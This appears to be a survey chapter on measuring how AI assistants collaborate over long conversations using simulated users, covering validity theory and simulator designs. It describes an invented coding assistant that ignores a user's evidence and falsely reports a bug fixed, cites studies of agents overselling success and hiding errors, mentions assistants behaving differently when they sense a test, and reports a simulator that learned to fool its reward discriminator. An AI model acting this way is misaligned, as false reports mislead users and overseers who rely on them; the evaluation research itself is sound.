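# Evaluating collaborative helpfulness in long interactions with simulated users

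## The three failures, the instruments and what a valid measurement requires

An AI assistant is a program, built around a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language and increasingly also edits files, runs commands, searches databases and drafts documents. People seldom get what they need in one exchange. They look at the result, correct it and ask again, so how well an assistant collaborates depends on how it behaves over the whole conversation. Recruiting people to test this is slow and expensive, so many researchers and developers now let a second program play the user, run the conversation to its end and score the outcome. The method comes from research on dialogue systems, an older field that studies programs that book tickets or give out bus times through conversation. Whether the scores show how an assistant treats real people is a question about measurement,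 and psychologists began developing the tools for answering it in the 1950s.

### Long interactions and the ways of testing them

A turn is one message from either side, and a session is the whole conversation about a task. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) adds a unit between the two, the exchange, which is two consecutive turns by different speakers.

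Researchers have not agreed on how many turns make a session long. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, which are assistants that write and run code. In command-line sessions, developers sent a median of 5 messages, but one session in twenty had 59 or more. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compiled two sets of real sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games with an agent. The easier set has a median of 7 user turns and the harder set a median of 26, and a tenth of the harder sessions have about 65 or more.

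How much the turns depend on each other matters more than how many there are. Tang and colleagues note that developers rarely give a complete specification at the start and instead refine the request as they see what the agent produces. In one collection of command-line sessions that the study draws on, users pushed back in 41 percent of turns, meaning they corrected, rejected or interrupted what the agent did. An assistant in a long interaction therefore has to find out what it wasn't told at the start, take correction, and report its work in a way the user can rely on when deciding what to do next.

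The most common instrument for testing language models, the static benchmark, leaves all of this out. Its inputs and scoring are fixed, so nothing the assistant does changes what it is asked next. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A static benchmark can contain conversation. An item might give the assistant ten turns from an old transcript and have it write the eleventh, but the conversation stops there.

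Recorded conversations cannot fix this, however many a developer has. If the assistant answered straight away, the record doesn't show what the user would have said if it had asked a question instead. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, an essay on two systems for training and testing collaborative assistants, gives this as the reason researchers keep using synthetic users despite their faults.

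A user simulator, or simulated user, is a program that plays the user's side of a conversation so that an assistant can be tested or trained without people. Most are prompted simulators, which are general language models given written instructions to act as a user. The instructions usually contain a role, some facts hidden from the assistant, and advice on how to behave. In a travel-planning test that the essay describes, the hidden facts were that two travelers wanted to visit two cities in New York, liked Mexican and Indian food, and had $6,300 to spend. Such instructions tell the simulated user to be vague at first and reveal details gradually, so that the assistant has to draw them out.

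A trained simulator also starts from a language model, but it is fine-tuned on messages that real users wrote to assistants. One example is UserLM, which was trained on WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares UserLM with several prompted simulators. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), assistants appear to perform substantially worse when the simulated user behaves more like a real one.

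The simulator supplies only the conversation, so scoring it requires a separate method. This can be simple when the task has a checkable end state. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, gives a simulated customer a list of things to get done, such as returning an order. The agent talks to the customer and changes a shop's database. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in Simulation* that the agent succeeds if the database ends in exactly the right state and the agent's messages contained all the information the customer needed. The score doesn't measure whether the customer enjoyed the interaction.

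The other common choice is a satisfaction score, which rates how content the user is. The rating can come from the user, from an observer who reads the conversation, or from a model that predicts what a person would have said. Deriu and colleagues treat modelling users and modelling judges as separate lines of work. To model judges, researchers collect ratings from people and fit a program to reproduce them. Today the judge is often an LLM judge, a language model that scores a conversation or a piece of work according to written instructions. One program can also act as both user and judge. In the travel-planning test, the simulated user graded each of the agent's actions on a five-point scale, and those grades determined when it lost patience and left.

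Simulated users replace studies with people, which take several forms. In one laboratory experiment that Deriu and colleagues cite, researchers recruited 36 people, gave them scenarios to work through with a spoken dialogue system and kept a supervisor in the room. In a field experiment in Pittsburgh, organisers redirected evening calls about bus times to the competing systems and asked the callers for feedback afterwards. Crowdsourcing platforms make it possible to recruit more people. To evaluate CollabLLM, an assistant trained to collaborate over many turns, researchers had 201 paid workers write documents with different assistants. These studies differ in how closely they resemble ordinary use. The Pittsburgh callers needed information about buses, while the laboratory subjects were following assigned scenarios, and a person with no stake in the answer may tolerate problems that a real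 customer would not.

### Three failures in one session

Three of the ways an assistant can fail its user are especially characteristic of long interactions, because each concerns how the two exchange information.

Stubbornness is sticking to a wrong assumption or approach after the user has given good reason to drop it. Clarification failure is not asking a question when the benefit of the answer would outweigh the burden of asking, or asking when it would not. Overclaiming is reporting more success, completeness or certainty than the evidence available to the assistant supports. These words come from everyday talk about people, but the definitions refer only to conduct, so a program can meet all three whether or not it has anything like a motive.

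An invented example shows how the three failures look together. The manager of a small training firm in Berlin asks a coding assistant to repair the firm's booking system. When she exports the list of courses to a spreadsheet, every date is a day early. The system stores each date as midnight at the start of that day, and the export writes that time in UTC, the world's reference time. Midnight on 14 March in Berlin is 23:00 on 13 March in UTC, so the spreadsheet shows the 13th. To fix this, the export must write each date in the time zone the firm means. The code doesn't specify that zone, but the manager could easily tell the assistant which one it is.

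The assistant opens the spreadsheet template, concludes that its date format is causing the problem and changes it. The manager answers that the dates are still early. She has also opened the raw export file, which the system writes before the template is used, and found the wrong dates already there. The assistant thanks her and rewrites a formula in the template. She objects again that the template cannot be the cause, and the assistant edits it a third time. It then runs the export, which finishes without an error message, and reports that it has fixed the bug and that all dates now export correctly. It has not compared any exported date with the one in the system or asked which time zone the dates are in.

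The assistant's first edit to the template is a mistake but not stubborn, since a date format is a sensible thing to suspect. The second edit is stubborn, because by then the manager has reported something that rules out the template as the cause. If she had only expressed doubt, the assistant might have been right to continue.

In the clarification failure, the assistant did not ask one question that would have taken her a few seconds to answer, and without the answer it could at best guess. It could also have made the opposite error by asking her which file contains the export code, which it could look up and she probably could not. Both errors occur in practice. In the CollabLLM study, participants found an ordinary model repetitive and inefficient when it was instructed to ask clarifying questions.

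The final report would count as overclaiming even if the third edit had worked, because the assistant's only evidence was that the export ran to the end, and it had also done that while the dates were wrong.

The three failures need not occur together. An assistant might ask about the time zone at once and fix the export properly but still report tests that it never ran, or it might stick to the template and then admit that the dates are still wrong. A single score for the whole session would hide these differences, and a developer who wants to correct one of the failures needs to know which one occurred.

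Similar episodes occur in real sessions. Tang and colleagues extracted 16,118 cases in which a developer's objection revealed a breakdown, and sorted them by form, allowing more than one label per case. In 27 percent, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and 44 percent of those misreadings arose because the agent had filled a gap in the request with a plausible guess. In 12 percent, it had misdiagnosed the technical problem, often because it settled too soon on a likely cause. In 23 percent, it had misreported its own work, typically by declaring success or completion too early. These categories differ from the three failures. For example, a wrong diagnosis counts as stubbornness only if the agent sticks to it despite good evidence against it. Because the method relies on developers' objections, it also misses any false report that nobody caught.

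That last gap is widest for overclaiming. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 transcripts of real coding work, uses "overselling success" to cover behaviours that include declaring unfinished tasks done, overstating certainty and concealing errors that persist. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports frequent overselling, and suggests that giving AI systems very hard or hard-to-check tasks makes it more common and more visible. The Berlin manager can check her dates in a minute, but someone who has asked for a statistical analysis may have no such check.

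### Reliability and construct validity

Suppose a tester turns the date-bug case into a scenario, runs it a hundred times with a simulated manager and finds stubbornness in thirty sessions, then runs it another hundred times and finds it in thirty-one. The measurement is reliable because repeating it gives nearly the same result, but it may still measure stubbornness poorly. For example, the scorer might count every session in which the assistant edits the template more than once, including those in which the manager asked it to.

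Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguish reliability from validity by how similar the measurement methods are. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, while validity shows in agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. They regarded the two as regions on one continuum, since methods can be more or less alike.

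Qualities such as stubbornness call for construct validity, which is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is said to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute assumed to be reflected in test performance. Observers can't see stubbornness directly, so they infer it from behavior. When they see an assistant edit a template for the third time, they infer a tendency that should also appear in other tasks.

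Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it could instead measure academic ambition, which would also make failure upsetting. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, and are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation. Cronbach and Meehl stress that such negative results are important because they rule out other interpretations of the score, in this case ambition.

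Several kinds of evidence bear on construct validity. Content evidence shows that the test's tasks fairly represent the situations of interest, so a test containing only date bugs would lack it. Criterion evidence shows that the score agrees with an independent measure of what the tester ultimately cares about, taken at the same time (concurrent validity) or later (predictive validity). Convergent evidence shows that different measures of the same attribute agree, and discriminant evidence shows that measures of different attributes do not agree too closely.

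People tend to forget the last of these, and its absence can be damaging. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. One benchmark, BBQ-accuracy, is meant to measure social bias. Its ranking of the models was closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks, so a good BBQ score may mainly reflect reasoning ability. Human ratings have a similar weakness called the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences each separate judgement. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1920 study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. Satisfaction scores may have this problem too, since users may rate an assistant as more honest because it is quick and courteous.

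Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined these strands into a single concept and insisted that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. The same simulated sessions might support a claim about which of two assistants finishes more tasks but not a claim about which is more honest. He named two main threats to validity. A test can leave out important parts of the construct, or something unrelated to the construct can affect the scores. Such unrelated factors can make a task easier or harder. If a simulated manager mentions Berlin in her opening message, the date-bug task becomes easier, which inflates the scores of assistants that never ask questions. If she contradicts herself from turn to turn, the task becomes harder for reasons unrelated to the assistants' willingness to listen.

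This leaves testers with a long list of possible studies and no order in which to do them. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed writing out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, including its assumptions, and then testing the assumptions that look most doubtful. His example is a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. This practice assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra without much systematic error, and that the pass mark is set correctly. It also assumes, usually without anyone noticing, that the remedial course works, because if it teaches nothing, even a flawless test gives no good reason to send students there.

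Nearly every use of a test involves two of the steps that Kane describes. Generalisation extends a result from the observations made to others of the same kind, such as those made on another day or with another examiner. Extrapolation extends it further, to behaviour that differs from the test in ways that may matter, such as using algebra in a physics class.

### The argument from simulated users to real ones

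Testers want to conclude that if assistant A was less stubborn than assistant B with simulated users, it will also be less stubborn with real people. This inference from the score depends on five premises, each of which can be false for a different reason.

The *occasion* premise is that the simulated user creates situations in which the failure would show. An assistant can fail to ask for the time zone only if the manager has not already supplied it, and it can be stubborn only if someone gives it a good reason to change course. The best-known threat is front-loading, in which the simulated user gives information at the start that a person would reveal only later or when asked. A tester can check this premise by reading the simulated sessions and counting the opportunities for each failure. If almost no session leaves out a needed fact, a low rate of clarification failure doesn't show that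 the assistant asks for missing facts. Opportunities need not be as frequent as in real life if the tester reports failures per opportunity, but they must be of the same kind. For example, a simulated manager whose only objection is "that is wrong" never offers evidence that would make persistence unreasonable.

*Reaction.* The simulated user must respond to the assistant as real users would, because what happens after the assistant's first mistake depends on the user's reply. Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in only 9 percent of their episodes. In nine out of ten of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3 percent it corrected itself unprompted. A simulated manager who accepts the first change to the template therefore ends the session before the assistant can show any stubbornness. One who keeps explaining may rescue an assistant that a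 real manager would have abandoned. To test this requirement directly, researchers can show real and simulated users the same false report of success at the same point in the same session. If their replies differ, the simulated users fail the requirement. There is reason to expect a difference, since Liu and colleagues' simulated users gave much more positive feedback than real ones.

*Detection.* The premise is that the score registers the failure and nothing else. Both of Messick's threats apply. A τ-bench-style check of the final state would correctly mark the date-bug session as a failure, but it could not show whether the assistant had been stubborn, had failed to ask or had merely written bad code. The manager might give an excellent satisfaction score after reading the final message, because she believes the report, but she would give a different score a day later, when customers arrive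 for a course on the wrong date. Evaluators can test the premise by planting a failure in some sessions, leaving it out of otherwise similar ones, and checking whether the score drops. It is just as important to check that the score does not drop when an assistant rightly holds its ground against a mistaken user, or when its messages are merely longer. If it does, the score is measuring something besides the failure.

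*Stability* means that another simulator, prompt or session length would give much the same result. This is Kane's generalisation, and it is the easiest premise to test because it requires no human participants. Results can easily change with the simulator. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer in τ-bench, the same agent's success rate moved between 67 and 76 percent. A shift of that size doesn't affect comparisons between assistants if all their scores shift together. It refutes the premise if it changes the assistants' ranking, or if a claim about one assistant's absolute failure rate depends on which simulator the tester chose.

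The transfer claim is that the score predicts how the assistant behaves with real users. This extrapolates from simulated users, so only data from people can test it. The claim would be refuted if the assistant that looked less stubborn with simulated managers turned out more stubborn with real ones, or if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Stable scores across simulators don't rule this out, since simulators built from similar models can agree with one another and share the same unrealistic patience. Even a perfect imitation of the user wouldn't guarantee transfer, because an assistant may behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* prefers transcripts of real work partly for this reason.

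A hypothetical example shows how much the early premises can distort a score. Suppose an assistant fails to ask in half of the cases where it should, the simulated users volunteer the missing fact in 80 percent of sessions, and the judge notices 60 percent of the failures that remain. The observed failure rate is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6 percent, although the true rate is 50 percent. A second assistant that fails half as often would score 3 percent. These scores still rank the two assistants correctly, but they are badly misleading about whether either is fit for use. If the simulated users volunteered more to one assistant than to the other, even the ranking could be wrong.

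When simulated and real users produce similar final results, this does not prove that the earlier steps of the measurement were valid. Two assistants might rank the same way with both kinds of user because one writes better code, even if the simulated sessions contained hardly any occasion for stubbornness. Liu and colleagues find that researchers who validate simulated-user tests often check only concurrent validity, which is whether the outcomes resemble those from real conversations, and not whether the conversations themselves do. Agreement on outcomes is useful, but it may not hold for the next generation of assistants, which may all write good code and differ only in how they treat the user.

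### The same argument for a static benchmark

A static benchmark needs an argument of the same form, but with emphasis on different premises. Its author creates the situation in which the failure could occur. To test for clarification failure, the author writes a request that omits the time zone. To test for stubbornness, the author writes a transcript that ends just after the manager has described the raw export file. The premise that the model needs to ask for clarification fails if the answer appears elsewhere in the item or if no sensible person would need to ask.

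No user reacts, so instead of the premise about reaction, the evaluation assumes that the frozen history resembles one the assistant under test could have reached by itself, and that the assistant's reply at that point reveals enough. An assistant that would have asked about the time zone in its first message instead starts one edit into another program's mistake. The assumption is false if assistants behave differently when they inherit a history than when they produce it.

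Detection is less safe than it looks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81 percent scored at least some answers by exact match, which leaves little room for a judge's discretion. But a scheme that requires an answer will mark a good question as wrong, and the BBQ case shows that a perfectly objective score can still measure the wrong construct. As *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* points out, people who rate single replies also tend to reward the immediate solution, because they never see the later turns in which a question would have helped.

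The tester checks stability by rewording the items or drawing new ones and seeing whether the results hold. Language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, but only 16 percent of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Finally, results from a single reply have to transfer to a whole session with a person. An assistant that yields to the first correction in a ten-turn transcript may go back to its old assumption twenty turns later, and no item that ends at the first correction can reveal this. Not all benchmarks address this gap. Of those in the review, 53 percent had some evidence of construct validity, and 31 percent compared their results with a more realistic setting. A static benchmark thus provides its occasions by design but is weak on transfer. With simulated users, the conversation can continue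 past the first correction, but the tester then has to show that a person might have produced the same objections, silences and approvals as the program.

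## How user simulators work

A user simulator has to determine what the user wants, what they say at each turn and when they leave. Designers set some of this before the session, and the program generates the rest during the conversation. Fixing more in advance gives every assistant the same task, which makes their scores comparable, but a fully scripted user can't react when an assistant does something unexpected. Since the 1990s, designers have tried different ways to keep simulated users on task while making them behave like people.

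### Replies drawn from counts

Most early simulators exchanged dialogue acts instead of sentences. A dialogue act is a short code for what an utterance does. For example, "I want to go to London" becomes an act of giving information with the destination set to London. This meant designers did not have to make the simulator generate language.

Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed perhaps the simplest statistical version, the bigram model, in 1997. It looks only at the system's last act and draws the user's reply at random, with probabilities that come from recorded dialogues:

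P(user act | system act) = (times the user act followed the system act) ÷ (times the system act occurred)

Suppose a restaurant system asked 200 callers what food they wanted. In reply, 140 named a cuisine, 40 named a cuisine and a district, and 20 hung up. The simulated caller will then give these responses with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The model doesn't store what the caller wants, so the simulated caller may ask for Italian food on one turn and Chinese on the next. The model also can't simulate a caller losing patience when the system repeats a question, because it doesn't keep track of earlier questions.

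Later designers added structure. The Levin model allows only answers that make sense for the question, and it sets one probability that the user gives the detail asked for and others that they volunteer more. Pietquin's model adds a simple goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction.

Researchers commonly used the same user model both to train a dialogue system and to test it. In 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues showed how misleading this can be in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. They fitted the bigram, Levin and Pietquin models to 697 recorded dialogues between people and four hand-built travel-booking systems. They then used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, to train a flight-booking strategy against each model. The strategy had to find out the origin, destination, date and time. In the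 final evaluation, it gained 25 points for each detail the user supplied and another 25 once the system had confirmed that detail, and it lost one point for every system action.

The strategy trained on the bigram model scored 129.9 with that model, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-built system. With the Pietquin model as the user, the same strategy scored 62.9. It had learned to repeat a detail back to the caller without asking anything, because the bigram model tended to respond to that. The Pietquin model seldom answered when the detail was right, so the strategy could spend several turns waiting for a reply while penalties accumulated. Strategies trained on the two better models still did well with the bigram model.

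Swapping user models did not expose every fault, however. All three strategies opened by asking for all four details at once, whereas the hand-built systems asked for between 24 and 43 percent of the missing details at a time. Schatzmann and colleagues expected real callers to be harder to understand when answering so many questions, and more likely to hang up. None of the three user models included these effects, so comparing them could not reveal the problem.

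### A goal and an agenda

*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the agenda-based simulator, which keeps the user consistent by storing a goal and an agenda. The goal consists of constraints (what the user needs) and requests (what the user has to find out). The agenda is a stack of dialogue acts that the user has yet to perform. At the start, the program turns each constraint into an act of informing and each request into an act of asking, and puts a goodbye at the bottom of the stack. At each turn, it takes a small random number of acts off the top to form the user's message.

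In an invented restaurant booking, the constraints are Italian food, the city centre, four people and seven o'clock. The requests are the restaurant's name and a booking reference. On the first turn *n* is 2, so the user asks for an Italian restaurant in the centre. The system mishears "Italian" as "Indian", so it answers that it is looking for an Indian restaurant in the centre and asks how many people are coming.

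The simulator now goes through the system's message item by item. "Indian" contradicts the goal, so the simulator puts a correction on top of the stack. In response to the question about the number of people, it places "four people" just below the correction, and a clean-up step deletes the older copy further down the stack. "Centre" agrees with the goal, so the simulator changes nothing.

On the second turn *n* is 1, and the user only corrects the cuisine. The party size stays on the stack, which gives the simulator a crude form of memory. The system accepts the correction and asks about price. The goal contains no price, so the simulator adds a moderate price as a new constraint and pushes an act stating it onto the stack.

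This time *n* is 3, and the user gives the price, the party size and the hour. The system books a table at a restaurant called Da Marco. The simulator now has the name, so it drops that question and asks for the reference on the fourth turn. After it gets the reference, only the goodbye is left.

Randomness is limited to how many acts the user performs at once, which act a given item from the system triggers, and how the goal may change. Schatzmann and colleagues set these probabilities by hand because they wanted to simulate users of new systems that had no recorded dialogues to learn from. Later work estimated the probabilities from data.

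They also tested a system trained on simulated dialogues with 40 people. It recommended a suitable venue in 145 of 160 conversations, although its speech recogniser got about 30 percent of the words wrong. This is good evidence that a hand-set simulator can train a system that works for people. It is weaker evidence that the simulated users behaved like the participants, who were following assigned scenarios that all had a solution.

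An agenda suits tasks that can be specified by filling in a form. The manager in Berlin could use one to report which dates are wrong, but she could argue that the template cannot be the cause only if the designer had already defined an act for that argument.

### Prompted simulators and the τ-bench family

When a language model plays the user, the designer can write the user's goal in ordinary prose and let the model choose the words. τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues released in 2024, set a pattern that many later tests follow. The simulated customer works from an instruction hidden from the agent. For example, the instruction might be to exchange a lamp for the brass version if it costs no more than the old one, and otherwise to ask for a refund. The agent has tools for looking up and changing orders, and a written policy with the shop's rules, such as getting the customer's explicit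 consent before altering an order. The customer can't see the policy or the order database.

The two then talk until the customer ends the conversation. If the agent finds that the brass lamp costs more, it should tell her, and when she says she would rather have a refund, get her consent and issue it. A program compares the database with the state the correct actions would have produced. For this check to be fair, the author must write the instruction so that only one final state is correct. As a result, the simulated customer has settled preferences about every choice that matters, unlike many real customers.

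The model determines the customer's wording, order of topics and patience, and in practice how quickly the customer discloses information. In the agenda-based simulator, the number *n* sets that rate. In τ-bench, the prompt instructs the model to reveal only what the current step requires, but the model may not comply. If the simulated customer accepts a store credit that the instruction never mentioned, the database ends in the wrong state and the agent is marked as having failed. Partly for this reason, later studies have used people as the customers.

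τ²-bench changed who can act. In τ-bench only the agent has tools, but a customer whose mobile data has stopped working is holding the phone, and a support agent has to tell her what to do with it. τ²-bench therefore gives the simulated customer tools of her own, for instance to read the phone's status or turn off airplane mode. Testers call this dual control. It makes the task harder for the agent, which must now give instructions that someone else can follow. It also ties the customer down in a useful way, since her reports about the phone can come from a simulated device and not from the language model's imagination. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, trace later extensions of the family to unstructured documents and to voice conversations in which both sides can speak at once.

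### Simulators trained on real messages

A prompted simulator follows its instructions well, but it tends to write like the assistant it was built to be. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, measured how much of a task users reveal in their first message. Real users revealed 56 percent on average, while two prompted models revealed 70 to 77 percent. This front-loading threatens the occasion premise.

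UserLM-8B is meant to avoid such habits by reversing the usual training. Developers normally train a chat model to predict the assistant's next message. UserLM-8B instead learns from the same kind of transcripts to predict the user's next message, given a short description of what the user wants. It also learns to emit a marker that ends the conversation. The designer specifies only the general intent, and the rest of the simulator's behavior comes from patterns in the transcripts. Its messages look more like those of real users, but it often drifts from the task or ends the conversation before stating all the requirements.

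The same trade-off appears in customer service. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 87,677 technical-support chats between customers and human staff at a telecommunications company, and compared these models with gpt-4o-mini, a much more general model, which they prompted. Sixteen volunteers judged pairs of whole conversations for realism without knowing which were real. On the resulting scale, real conversations scored 1111, the best small model 1103 and gpt-4o-mini 845.

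gpt-4o-mini also rated how well each customer followed its role description. It gave itself 4.82 out of 5, the small model 4.12 and the real customers 4.15. It may have favoured its own output, but the real customers' score suggests that following a role perfectly is unrealistic. A trained classifier could tell the small model's conversations from real ones about 98 percent of the time, so they differed in ways the volunteers did not notice.

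UserLM-2.0, which Gul and colleagues released in October 2026, tries to get both properties at once. They first trained a model on user messages, much as for UserLM-8B, and then improved it with reinforcement learning. After each simulated conversation the model received this reward:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 1 or 0. The simulator scores 0 and loses the whole reward if it copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or takes on the assistant's role. Coverage is the proportion of the task's details that the user's messages convey, according to an LLM judge. The judge has the full list of details while the simulator sees a more abstract description, so the simulator scores poorly if it just paraphrases that description. Termination adds 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after covering everything and subtracts 0.2 if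 it ends the conversation too soon.

Naturalness is scored by a discriminator, a small model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. The simulator earns 1 point if the discriminator rates its messages as more likely real than simulated. When the discriminator was kept fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to fool it every time by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

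In the final test, a conversation counted as valid if it passed the quality check, ended properly, covered at least 80 percent of the details and fooled at least one of three discriminators. The table gives the results in percent. "Fooled one" is the share of conversations that fooled at least one discriminator.

| Who plays the user | Details covered | Fooled one | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
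| UserLM-8B | 64.2 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| SFTUser-14B, best earlier simulator | 60.7 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 96.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

UserLM-2.0 produces valid conversations more than three times as often as the best earlier simulator. Much of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, since the starting model already produced valid conversations 27.8 percent of the time. The measure also wrongly rejects about one real conversation in five.

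The reinforcement learning mainly made the simulator better at staying on task, but by the strictest test it also made the messages less natural. In that test, Gul and colleagues trained a separate discriminator against each simulator. On average, the discriminator assigned a 25.3 percent probability of being real to the starting model's conversations, but only 9.4 percent to UserLM-2.0's. The share of conversations that at least one discriminator classified as real still rose slightly, because UserLM-2.0 did better against Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Less natural messages are probably acceptable to a tester who needs the simulator to convey every requirement, but might not be to someone studying how users react to a false report.

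Simulating users in longer tasks remains difficult. When a task had seven separate details, only 12.6 percent of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, although no earlier simulator exceeded 1 percent. In training, the simulated user had at most five turns, always with the same assistant model, and the source conversations contained no files or tools. A coding session with dozens of user messages is therefore well outside what the model has learned.

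### Users rebuilt from coding sessions

Unlike those chat transcripts, recorded coding sessions show a developer responding to changes in actual files. A tester still can't replay them unchanged, because a message like "Undo that commit" makes no sense to an agent that never made the commit.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the developer's original requests but changes when they arrive. The researchers searched 11,260 sessions for ones whose code they could restore and whose outcome they could check, which yielded 109 tasks. For each task, they recorded what the developer wanted and what prompted each follow-up message. After every turn by the new agent, a language model playing the developer reads a summary of what the agent did and decides whether to speak. By default it stays silent, but it can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell it to look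 at something outside the conversation. The original requests and their order keep the simulated developer on task.

In a blind test, four people compared simulated sessions with the originals and had to pick the real user. They picked the simulated user in 46 percent of 312 judgements, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

SWE-Interact takes its 75 tasks from three existing coding benchmarks, which normally give the agent complete instructions at once. Raghavendra and colleagues instead give those instructions to a simulated developer, which starts with a vague request and adds requirements one at a time. Its manner is based on the most common type of user in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions. This type, which labellers call the "Expert Nitpicker", is brief, direct and particular about details. The simulated developer can also run commands to read the agent's files,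 but it can't change them or run tests. Real developers check work in much the same way, and the Berlin manager did something similar when she opened the raw export.

The best agents solved about half of the tasks with complete instructions and about a quarter with this simulated developer. Not all of the drop reflects poor collaboration. About 12 percent of the labels for reasons for failure marked a requirement that the simulated developer had never passed on, so the agent could hardly have met it.

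Results also varied with the model that played the user. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the developer, GPT 5.5 solved 19 of the 75 tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 17. With GPT 5.5 as the developer, GPT 5.5 solved 18 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 23. These are single runs and the gaps are small, so chance could explain the reversal, but it would refute the stability premise if it held up. To limit such variation, *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the available facts and the user's manner at each turn in advance, so the simulator chooses only which fact to give and how to word it.

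*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compares these designs and a new one on 89 recorded sessions. The new simulator stores each of the developer's requests, the criteria for accepting the work, and the circumstances that prompted the request. For example, it might record that the developer asked for a new test only after the feature existed. After each turn by the agent, a language model checks which criteria the work meets and which requests have become relevant, then writes a reply in the developer's style.

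Each design had a different typical fault. A simulator prompted with the whole list of goals asked for something too early in 78 percent of replays. SWE-Interact's user asked for extra work that the real developer had never wanted, such as another round of checks, in 70 percent of replays. In 96 percent of replays, SWE-Together's user let the agent carry on at least once where the real developer had stepped in, typically because none of the recorded messages fitted what the new agent was doing. An LLM applied these labels, so the percentages may be imprecise.

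That passivity is consistent with the blind test, since a developer who says "go on" is believable. But it distorts measurements of stubbornness. When an agent persists in a mistake, the simulated user objects less than a person would, so counting the user's corrections makes the agent look less stubborn than it is.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the simulators react to what an agent does. They replayed each session with one agent told to repeat the actions that the real developer had objected to and another told to avoid them. If the simulated developer responds sensibly, the second agent should finish more of the work with fewer messages from the user. With SWE-WhatIf, the second agent won 66 percent of the comparisons, where chance would give 50. With the other three designs, it won between 51 and 56 percent, which chance could explain, so those simulators had trouble distinguishing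 the two agents.

SWE-WhatIf also has two limitations that affect how it handles overclaiming. It counts any outcome the developer did not object to as accepted. If the Berlin manager had believed the report that her dates were fixed and closed the session, a simulator built from the recording would treat the wrong dates as acceptable. The simulator also reads every command the agent runs and every result, which a real developer may only skim, so in other sessions it could catch a false report that the developer would have missed.

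## Simulated users compared with real people

The most direct way to check a simulated user is to replace it with a person while keeping the instructions, assistant and scoring the same. Any difference in the results must then come from the user or from chance. Several research groups made such comparisons in 2025 and 2026, mostly with customer-service and shopping tasks. None set out to measure stubbornness, clarification failure or overclaiming, but their results are still relevant to the premises of reaction, stability and transfer.

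### Success rates with people and with simulators

Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks in τ-bench with different simulated customers, always using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the agent. The agent succeeded between 67.0 and 71.3 percent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o or Kimi-K2-Thinking played the customer, and 75.9 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accounts for most of the nine-point spread between simulators. Sonnet 4.5 is newer than the benchmark and may have seen its tasks in training, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the higher success rate came from a more capable simulator or from prior exposure to the tasks. Either way, a tester who tried two agents with different simulators could easily credit one agent with an advantage that came from its simulator.

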